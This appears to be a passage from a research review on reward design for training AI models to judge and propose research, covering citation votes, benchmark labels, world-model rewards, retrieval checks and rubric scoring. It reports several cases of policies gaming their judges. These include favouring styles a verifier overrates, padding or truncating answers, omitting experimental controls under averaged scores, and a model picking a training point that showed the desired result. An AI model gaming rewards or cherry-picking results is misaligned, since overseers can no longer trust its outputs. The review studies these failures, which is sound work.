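Every comparison used for this reward has exactly one winner, so in a group of eight, the average idea always wins 3.5 of its 7 comparisons. The average reward is therefore always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. Because this average cannot rise during training, checking whether the ideas are improving requires comparing them with something outside the group.

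For that comparison, Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on ideas from the Thinker before and after training. The trained version won 81.5% of comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers dated from after the training period. The small judge and the three large graders come from different developers, so the improvement was not merely a result of exploiting the small judge's quirks.

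The graders had to say which paper would have the higher citation count, using the same prompt as the judge in training. Tong and colleagues defend this by noting that the three-model vote picks the more-cited paper in 84.4% of SciJudgeBench pairs. But those pairs consist of published papers, most of which describe finished work. The Thinker's abstracts describe work that nobody has done, and training had selected them for winning this comparison, so the vote could be much less reliable on them.

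The three graders also voted on contests between the trained Thinker's ideas and their own. The Thinker won 54.2% of these contests on average, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but won only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. If the graders prefer their own style, this setup would have counted against the Thinker. A better test would be to carry out a sample of its ideas from before and after training, which Tong and colleagues leave to future work.

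### Results reported in papers

Benchmark scores are a more direct measure of whether an idea works. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) turned them into labels by using a language model to extract competing methods and their scores from conference papers, and to describe each method without its results. The researchers compared two methods only if the same paper reported both, because different papers may use different settings. The winner was the method that did better on a majority of at least three benchmarks.

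This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers, but nobody checked the training pairs. The most common error was getting the direction of a score wrong. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacking a model but bad in one about defending it. When other students rechecked a sample, they found that 11% of the labels were still wrong, and it took four rounds to bring this down to 2.5%.

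GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training. Training it on the 6,000 labels and adding a system that searched earlier papers for related evidence raised its score to 77%. Training it on its own written reasoning instead gave 48%.

The comparison with people was much smaller. Twenty-five researchers in language processing predicted the results of 45 pairs, with five researchers assigned to each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best-scoring expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the experts' total to 27. These results are decent evidence that experts find the task hard, but they only weakly support the claim that the model is better than a good expert.

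Another test used 35 ideas from a study of AI-generated research proposals. Researchers had run the experiments but not published them, so no model could have seen the results. The system was right 63.6% of the time. This figure is more relevant than the 77% for a judge meant to reward new ideas, though the sample is small.

### Leaderboards

Mule and colleagues extended this approach to small models and single benchmarks. They collected scores from Papers with Code, a website (now closed) that ranked published methods on each benchmark. For each method, they found the paper that had introduced it and used a language model to describe the idea without its name, date or results. They put the scores on a common scale and kept pairs of methods whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three of the leaderboard's standard deviations. The dataset has 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards, and 869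 of the pairs are reserved for testing.

Their best result on this test came from supervised training, without reinforcement learning. The model reads the goal and the two ideas and assigns a probability to each label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, the same rule used to train a reward model on human choices. Every example pushes the model towards the right answer, even one it would almost never have produced, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples.

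After this training, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training. Mule and colleagues give two scores for untrained models. The 30% in the abstract is for Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 20.13% in the introduction is for Qwen3-8B answering without reasoning. The trained Qwen3-8B also answered without reasoning, so its 77.1% should be compared with the 20.13%. Here too, a model had to be right in both orders, so an untrained model could score below 50%.

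Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its choices. Because reinforcement learning on the untrained model had led to the reward hacking described in the first section, they first trained the model on examples of reasoning. They found usable explanations in the papers for only 170 training pairs. Training on these brought Qwen3-8B to 37.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.35%. Starting instead with explanations written by GPT-5, kept only where GPT-5 had chosen the right idea, led to a slightly lower final score of 68.9%.

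The two outside tests in the table give a different picture of what the models learned.

| Model | Main test (869 pairs) | Other fields, 2024 onwards (705 pairs) | Pairs from the 2025 project (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no reasoning | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Trained directly on labels | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Reasoning examples, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
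| Reasoning examples, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

The main test barely measures forecasting, because its ideas are no newer than the training ideas. Mule and colleagues kept the training and test ideas separate, but they split them within each time period. Qwen3-8B's original training data may also have included many of the papers. On newer benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the 16-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared. That test was also harder because it included pairs with nearly equal scores.

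Mule and colleagues' small model scored 67.5% on the pairs from the 2025 project. They compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1, but that was GPT-4.1's score before training. After training, it reached 77% on the project's own test set. The small model still did well on data that other researchers had built by a different method, which is the best evidence that it learned something general about which methods work.

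The model that did best on both outside tests had explanations that had shrunk to remarks like calling an idea "more recent", so a developer should not treat such a judge's explanations as evidence for its verdicts.

### What a benchmark label measures

A leaderboard label shows that one reported score was higher than another. The 2025 project compared methods within one paper, where the conditions are usually similar, but the person running the comparison often invented one of the methods and had a reason to tune it more carefully. Mule and colleagues compared scores across papers, which reduces this problem but adds another. The winning entry may have scored higher because it used a larger model or more data, not because its idea was better.

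Either way, errors in the scores carry over to the labels. In the retests described in the first section, some published gains disappeared over repeated runs. Dropping pairs with nearly equal scores, as Mule and colleagues did, removes many of the comparisons that chance could have decided, but it can't correct a score that is high because the method overfitted the benchmark. A judge trained on these labels learns which ideas tend to have high reported scores, but the training doesn't distinguish those from ideas that work.

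Published results are also selective. Researchers seldom publish a method that failed to beat its baselines, so a judge trained on papers gets few examples of failure, the most common outcome in research.

### Research world models

Logs of past experiments contain the failures as well. Wang and colleagues, whose 2,653 records of machine-learning experiments came up in the first section, used them in October 2026 to study what they call research world models. A research world model predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Its input is a description of the setup (the model, data, budget and standard recipe), a proposed change, and a list of earlier experiments with their results. Its output is a number, the predicted gain over the standard recipe:

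predicted gain = M(setup, proposed change, earlier records)

Here M is an ordinary language model, by default Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Wang and colleagues put the records into the prompt and did no training.

Spearman correlation measured how well the predicted ranking of changes matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. Across five setups, the average was 0.51 with no records and 0.77 with records from the same setup. On a different group of five setups, using records only from other setups raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73, though the improvement in two of the five was small enough to be chance.

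Records of similar experiments mattered more than the choice of model. On one setup, the best of 13 language models scored 0.62 without the records, and the worst scored 0.64 with them. The records also evidently helped far more than longer reasoning. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved its score from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas giving it the records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89.

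Such predictions are also cheap, at about $6.30 to score 16 proposed changes, compared with about $127 to run a single typical experiment. When the model could choose three of the 16 to run, records from the same setup cut the average gap between the best of the 16 and the best of the three chosen by 58%.

A measured gain is the most direct label in this section because it comes from running the change under known conditions, but it is still noisy. Wang and colleagues measured pretraining results in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. In the setup with the most autoregressive pretraining records, repeating the unchanged recipe with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.0054. The records cut the average shortfall in that setup from 0.0028 to 0.0007, an improvement smaller than the standard deviation. Each record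 comes from one run, so some of the "best" changes may have scored well by luck. A measured gain also doesn't show how the change would perform with other models or budgets, as the Muon example in the first section illustrates.

### Using predicted results as reward

The next step is to train a policy to propose experiments, using their predicted results as the reward. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* did this in August 2026 by replacing the real score of an agent's solution with one predicted by a language model of the same kind as the agent. The rest of the training was unchanged. The paper acknowledges that a predicted outcome can differ from the real one. When it does, training pushes the agent towards whatever the predictor overrates.

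*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to the way a small language model is trained. The paper estimates that using real experimental results as feedback would cost over $16 million, even for a modest run. With 100 updates, 32 situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, the run would need 25,600 experiments, each taking 45 GPU-hours.

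So they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as a research world model, with 100 real records in its prompt. The reward was based on the gain GPT-6 Sol predicted for each proposal, so unlike a binary reward, it distinguished a large improvement from a tiny one. They rescaled the predicted gain for each task so that one task couldn't dominate the training, then added a bonus for less common kinds of change and a penalty for repeating an earlier proposal. At three points during training, they ran about 30 to 40 of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the real results to its prompt.

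The final proposals were judged by running them, so the results are much stronger evidence than the votes on the Scientific Thinker's ideas. On tasks kept out of training, the trained policy's average proposal for ordinary language models improved the result by 0.017 bits per byte. The untrained policy's proposals made it worse by 0.008, and GPT-6 Sol's improved it by 0.0065. The trained policy therefore did better than GPT-6 Sol, the model that supplied its rewards, perhaps because predicting the effect of a change from past records is easier than thinking of a good one.

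The gains varied widely, and most came from one model family, Qwen3. Without Qwen3, the average improvement was 0.0044, compared with at most 0.0031 for the alternatives. On another family, NanoChat, the trained policy's proposals made results slightly worse on average. Across all the ordinary language models, 39% of its proposals made results worse.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version whose world model used only its original 100 records. Early on, it ranked pairs of the policy's proposals correctly 72% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing, compared with 61% in the version with added results. Accuracy fell so far because the policy had moved towards proposals that the records didn't cover and the predictor overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted a clear gain from a harmful change to NanoChat's training that the original records didn't mention. With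 only those records, the change spread from about 30% of NanoChat proposals to 79%. In the version with added results, the change was tested seven times and made things worse in five, and its share fell to 8%.

Adding real results did not always help. In another variant, Lin and colleagues chose the proposals to run at random instead of taking the highest-rated ones. One proposal in the first batch replaced part of a model's attention mechanism and happened to improve performance on its task by 1.43%. That result was correct, but GPT-6 Sol, the world model, then began to predict gains from the same change on other tasks. By the end of training, that change made up 53% of the policy's proposals on held-out tasks from that model family, where it hurt performance on average.

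## Breaking a judgment into yes-or-no checks

A citation count or a benchmark score labels a whole paper or idea at once. Developers can instead break the judgment of a long answer into questions that a judge can answer with yes or no. They can check the answer's factual claims against documents, or check the answer against a rubric written for the task. With either approach, they also have to choose a rule for combining the verdicts into one reward, and changing that rule can change what the policy learns even when the questions stay the same.

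### Checking answers against documents

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two language models to make fewer false statements. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, has four steps:

1. Before training, they collected prompts from real chatbot conversations, searched the web using an existing answer to each prompt, and saved up to ten pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages.
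2. During training, the policy writes an answer, and a keyword search picks the eight passages from the saved pages that best match it.
3. A larger model, the verifier, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

One wrong date changes the score from 1 to 0, however good the rest of the answer is. The training is otherwise ordinary GRPO.

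The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. It also includes a version trained with a graded reward called VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the documents support.

| Measure | Untrained | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
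| Average of ten tests of other skills, including AlpacaEval | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The model improved mostly by leaving things out. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of factual questions with known answers, the trained model answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess, the model was as accurate as it was before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

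The short-answer results are the stronger evidence because they rely on answer keys. For long answers, another language model compared the claims with retrieved passages, which is close to what the verifier did during training. The results for other skills may look slightly better than they should, since Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of the ten scores fell by more than 10%.

Chen and colleagues prefer a binary reward because a model can raise a graded one without correcting anything. Suppose an answer contains nine true claims and one false one, so its graded score is 0.90. Adding ten obvious true claims raises the score to 19/20, or 0.95. The binary reward is 0 in both cases because the false claim is still there. The researchers found that training on the graded reward encouraged vague statements and true but irrelevant ones.

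A two-valued score isn't enough by itself, though. Answer quality still fell when the graded score was converted to 1 or 0, with a cutoff at half the claims. When the verifier still checked the whole answer but rated it from 0 to 10, the policy learned to write in styles that the verifier overrated. The method apparently needs both the single check for contradictions and the strict pass mark.

Longer answers are less likely to pass. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims passes 35% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 4% of the time. The easiest way to get more 1s is therefore to write less. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the policy gave brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

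### When the sources agree on something false

This method gives a 1 to a correct answer, but also to "I don't know" and to any false statement that the retrieved passages don't contradict. Such false statements are a particular problem in research, because no document reports the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

A false claim can even match every source. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbook writers repeated the number for about thirty years. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published a better count of 46. If binary retrieval-augmented reward used a library from 1950, the policy would get a reward of 1 for writing that humans have 48 chromosomes, because the retrieved passages would support it, and 0 for writing 46. Retrieving more passages wouldn't help, because their authors were mostly repeating earlier counts.

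### Rewarding the evidence as well as the verdict

A stricter judge can require evidence for a claim instead of just an absence of contradictions. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models to do this. The policy here is itself the judge. It reads a claim, searches a fixed collection of documents up to three times, and answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information". It also lists the passages that justify its verdict. The reward is

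reward = label × validity weight + evidence overlap + format

The label term is 2 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Evidence overlap is the number of passages that appear in both the policy's list and the answer key, divided by the number that appear in either. The format term is 1 if the policy followed the required layout and 0 if not.

The validity weight guards against lucky guesses. It is 1 if the policy listed every passage in the key, 0.5 if it listed more than half, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the key has three passages and the policy correctly answers "refute", listing two of them and one irrelevant passage. The label term is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5, and the format term is 1, for a total of 2.5 out of 4. A policy that guessed "refute" and listed only an irrelevant passage would score 1, all from the format term. When He and colleagues removed the validity weight,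 one of their models began to find all the evidence less often after about 60 training steps.

If the right verdict is "not enough information", the weight is always 1, since there may be no passages to find, so the full label reward is easiest to earn on this verdict. On SciFact, a set of expert-written claims about research papers, training a 3-billion-parameter model raised the share of claims with both the right verdict and the right evidence from 22.8% to 38.8%, about the same as GPT-4o's 38.3%. More than half of the gain came from claims with too little evidence to decide, where the share rose from 63.7% to 90.3%. The share rose only from 2.1% to 11.4% on claims the papers supported, and from 2.5% to 14.8% on claims they contradicted.

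So the trained model was good at recognising when it couldn't decide, but it failed on more than 85% of the claims it could have decided. Many of those failures were in the evidence, because the verdict alone was right for 63.4% of all claims. The claims were also relatively clear cases, because He and colleagues kept only the roughly 70% that GPT-4o had judged perfectly when given the evidence.

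Requiring evidence helps with new claims, because a claim that no document mentions counts as "not enough information" instead of passing. It doesn't catch errors in the documents themselves. In the chromosome example, a judge trained on the 1950 library would still earn the full reward for answering "support" and listing the textbooks that gave the wrong count.

### Checking citations

If the policy writes a report with citations, each claim comes with a source, so the judge doesn't have to search for one. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, split the check into two questions: whether the source is relevant to the claim, and whether it supports the claim. In one of their examples, the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't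 support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums.

A tool that checks citations can easily skip the question that matters for truth, which is whether the source supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, warns that tools that only confirm a cited case exists will fail to flag real cases that don't support the argument.

For their test, Leung and colleagues generated a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by adding factual errors or irrelevant sources. The report contained 624 pairs of claims and citations, so the two questions gave 1,248 yes-or-no decisions. Six language models proposed labels. A human reviewer checked every label and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed.

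Eight judges then answered the same questions. Leung and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the judge accepts. On relevance, the cheap GPT-5-mini came first with 0.908. But 79.3% of the sources were relevant, so a judge that accepted everything would score about 0.885, and six of the eight judges scored lower than that. On factual support, only 18.4% of the citations passed, so accepting everything would score 0.31. The judges scored between 0.649 and 0.750, too close together to rank them.

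An expensive judge therefore had no clear advantage on this report. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on factual support, cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini. Judges with similar scores could still make opposite mistakes, some accepting too many bad citations and others rejecting too many good ones.

The questions about relevance and factual support were also hard to keep separate. Most disputes about relevance involved sources that were on the right topic but had the wrong facts, and the relevance question didn't make clear that the judge should ignore accuracy. On the disputed decisions about factual support, the six labelling models agreed with the human reviewer between 43% and 67% of the time.

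*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also found that a small model can do this job. On 208 SciFact claims, a 3-billion-parameter verifier separated supported claims from unsupported ones about as well as GPT-4o. But when five verifiers checked the same AI-written text, the highest estimate of the share of unsupported citations was three to six times the lowest. The verifiers had different thresholds for calling a citation unsupported, so if they were used as rewards, the same policy would get a reward of zero much more often from some than from others.

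### Turning criteria into a reward

Documents are less useful for judging a research plan, because the plan describes work that nobody has done yet. A rubric can list what a good plan should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards with a weighted sum:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Grading with an answer key is the simplest case of this formula, where the only criterion is that the answer matches the key.

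RLBFF, described earlier, took its yes-or-no principles from readers' comments. Gunjal and colleagues instead had a language model write the criteria, with and without a reference answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a policy trained on a simple rating from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 32.0% when the model had no reference answer and 35.9% when it had one. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. The model's rubrics were therefore about as useful as the human ones, provided that it had seen a reference answer.

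### Rubrics for research plans

Published papers can provide those good answers for research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each paper and write down the researchers' goal, a list of features a good plan would need, and a summary of a solution. A second model cut the list to ten. The machine-learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training goals, each from a different conference paper.

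The policy, a 30-billion-parameter model, is given only the goal. The judge is a frozen copy of the same model, but it is also given the criteria and the solution. Recognising a listed feature in a plan is easier than thinking of it, so a model can usefully grade plans that are better than those it could write.

In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some criteria restate parts of the goal, such as the requirement that the process be fully automatic. Others cover details missing from the goal, such as how to decide when to stop revising. One criterion requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools, which looks more like the paper's own method than a general requirement. A plan that took a different approach would lose that point even if it worked better.

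For each criterion, the judge lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks, for instance by being vague or overlooking a flaw. The criterion counts as met only if this list is empty. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required formatting. In early experiments without the length limit, plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion. Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem, because a check for contradictions rewards leaving things out.

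Both the criteria and the guidelines contributed to the results. In tests with a smaller policy, training raised the share of criteria met, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4, from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share rose to only 20.9% without the criteria for each goal, and to 19.8% without the guidelines.

To find out whether people agreed, Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the model's plans from before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes set aside for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for two. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

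| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. The low score for feasibility fits a weakness in the judge. As training went on, the judge rated the plans as more efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient.

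Experts judged the plans better, but nobody carried them out, so the study doesn't show whether they work better in practice. The model may have learned general habits of thoroughness more than knowledge of any field. A panel of language models judged that a version trained on medical papers met 15% more of the criteria for machine-learning goals than the untrained model did.

### Replicating published figures

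A judge has more evidence to assess if the policy has run an experiment. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an AI agent has to recreate one figure showing a paper's results. The agent gets the paper without that figure and has one hour and a seventh of an H200 graphics processor to do the work. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

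Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. The rubric covers how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the results support the paper's claim, how faithful the experiment is, how well the agent used its budget, and whether it acted honestly. One rubric is for a 2002 paper that compared LSTMs, a type of neural network, with and without extra links called peephole connections. An agent gets 0 for faithfulness if it trains only one version, 0.5 if it trains both but leaves out some of the peephole connections, and 1 if it makes a proper comparison.

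These five scores are graded rather than yes-or-no, and the reward is their average. The judge, GPT-5.5 working as a coding agent, sees the original figure and has ten minutes to inspect the agent's code and rerun it if necessary. In the later stages of training, Falck and colleagues averaged three such judgments for each attempt. They also had the judge indicate which steps deserved the most credit, which plain GRPO doesn't do. When they removed these step weights late in training, the policy's performance collapsed about 50 training steps later.

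To check the judge, they asked 19 experts to rank attempts at ten tasks. They chose tasks on which the judge often disagreed with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 like the Spearman correlation.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Rubric judge and experts | 0.19 |
| Simpler judge and experts | 0.15 |
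| One expert and another | 0.30 |
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 |
| Simpler judge, run twice | 0.46 |

A tau of 0.19 means the judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Where the two judges disagreed about a pair, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but this could be luck (p = 0.109). The rubrics clearly made the verdicts more consistent, which is useful in training, but the study gives only weak evidence that they made the verdicts more correct. Agreement with experts may be higher on less disputed tasks.

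Falck and colleagues used this judge to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the experiments and directs GPT-5.5 to write the code. Faraday scored higher than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 working alone on 60% of the test tasks. Its average score was 8% above GPT-5.5's and 6% above Claude's. Automatically improving GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds barely narrowed the gap. However, the same kind of judge supplied both these scores and Faraday's training rewards, so Faraday, unlike Claude, had been trained to score well with it.

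In a second study, experts ranked Faraday's attempt above both others in 29 of 41 cases, when chance would give about 14. Falck and colleagues had picked only attempts that the judge scored at least 0.2 points above both others. The study therefore supports the judge's verdicts when Faraday leads by that much, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

Some of the differences do look like better science on Faraday's part. In one attempt at another figure about LSTMs, the network failed to learn at first, and the coding model tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5 working alone steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a point in training that showed the desired result.

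### Scoring a plan that lacks its control

Averaging lets success on one criterion make up for failure on another, but in research a single omission can make the rest of the work useless. Suppose the goal is to test whether a new filter for training data improves a language model. A policy proposes to train a model further on filtered data and compare it with the original model. If the new model scores higher, the gain could come from the filter or simply from the extra training. To tell which, the experiment needs a control: another copy of the model given the same amount of extra training on unfiltered data.

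A rubric for this goal might have five criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used:

- The plan includes the control (essential, 1.0).
- It repeats each training run with several random seeds (important, 0.7).
- It states in advance what result would count as success (important, 0.7).
- It uses several benchmarks (important, 0.7).
- It estimates the cost (optional, 0.3).

The policy's plan meets every criterion except the control. Another plan includes the control but uses only one benchmark and doesn't estimate the cost. The table shows both plans' scores under five rules.

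| Scoring rule | Plan without the control (4 of 5 met) | Plan with the control (3 of 5 met) |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weighted sum, but 0 if an essential criterion fails | 0 | 0.71 |
| Weighted sum of groups whose criteria must all hold | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Averaging the checks gives the higher reward to the wrong plan, the one without the control, and GRPO magnifies the error. In a group with four plans of each kind, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Every plan without the control gets an advantage of +1, and every plan with it gets −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. Training would teach the policy to leave out the control.

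The weighted sum gives both plans 2.4 / 3.4, so it provides no training signal for choosing between them. Any weight above 1.0 for the control would put the better plan ahead. But the plan without the control would score below half only if the control's weight were above 2.4, the combined weight of all the other criteria.

All-or-nothing scoring correctly gives the bad plan no reward, but it gives the better plan none either, so the policy learns only once it happens to write a complete plan. If it meets each criterion independently 60% of the time, 8% of its plans are complete, and about half of all groups of eight contain no complete plan. Chen and colleagues could use such a strict rule because their policy could pass by deleting a doubtful claim, whereas a research plan that lacks a control can't be fixed by deleting parts of it.

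The last two rules in the table allow some partial credit while giving the control its proper importance. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the weighted sum to 0 if any essential criterion fails, or if two or more are only partly met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes the grouped version. In the table, the control, the seeds and the definition of success form one group, and the benchmarks and the cost form another. The plan without the control loses all credit for the first group and scores 1.0 / 3.4.

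The grouped version was tested on medical questions. Training with a weighted sum raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on detailed criteria for each case from 26.6 to 32.1. A language model also graded the answers on separate criteria from physicians for whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, and this score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long, and in one, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

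The weighted sum favoured such answers even before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3. Their full method also voids a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. Training with it gave scores of 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores are better than the weighted sum's, but the second is still far below the untrained model's.

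Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score recovered nearly 40%. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from an overall score, but such a score doesn't show which criterion decided the reward. It is unclear how far the medical results apply to science. Two language models compared answers to science questions from before and after training with the weighted sum. One preferred the answers from before training 1% of the time, and the other preferred them 90% of the time.

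Nominal weights can be misleading too. If the judge gives graded scores, it may separate good answers from bad ones by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. Criteria with equal weights then contribute unequally to the reward, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out. Criteria can also depend on each other. For instance, a plan with no control shouldn't earn credit for analysing the control's results. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this by linking the criteria in a graph.

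None of these rules can penalise a missing control that isn't in the rubric. Goel and colleagues drew their criteria from published papers, so if the original researchers forgot a control, the rubric will probably omit it too. Even when the rubric includes the control, whoever writes it has to mark the control as essential, which requires noticing that extra training alone could explain the result.

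## Training a judge on a small number of expert ratings

When someone objects that extra training alone could explain a result, someone has to judge how much the objection weakens the plan. Citation counts and benchmark scores don't measure this, and often no document settles it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody can realistically find out the true answer and no accepted method can settle it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. One example is whether people have free will.

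Much of the thinking about risks from AI is also of this kind, which is why Cooper and colleagues want models to get better at it. (Not everyone agrees. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that weakness at such reasoning is a large part of what makes current AI systems safe.)

Cooper and colleagues asked experts to rate arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Rating an argument as a reply to a particular text also helps, because its importance can depend on the text. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when the amount of good is infinite is a serious reply to a general defence of utilitarianism, but nearly irrelevant to one that covers only finite cases.

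### Rating critiques

The resulting dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), had 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
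| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality × strength |

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a position says that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either one. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. If X were false, that chance would drop to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The chance of Z also falls by 1/6, from 75% to 62.5%.

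Raters often couldn't agree on how much of a critique's weakness came from low centrality and how much from low strength, because it is seldom clear exactly which claim a critique attacks. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of centrality and strength.

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what someone believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique begins with almost the same words but is directed at the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people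 ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is already a moral claim. Raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

### How far raters and models agree

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people added 512 ratings. Short critiques of short positions took 5 to 15 minutes each to rate. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, though they could often tell when a language model had written it.

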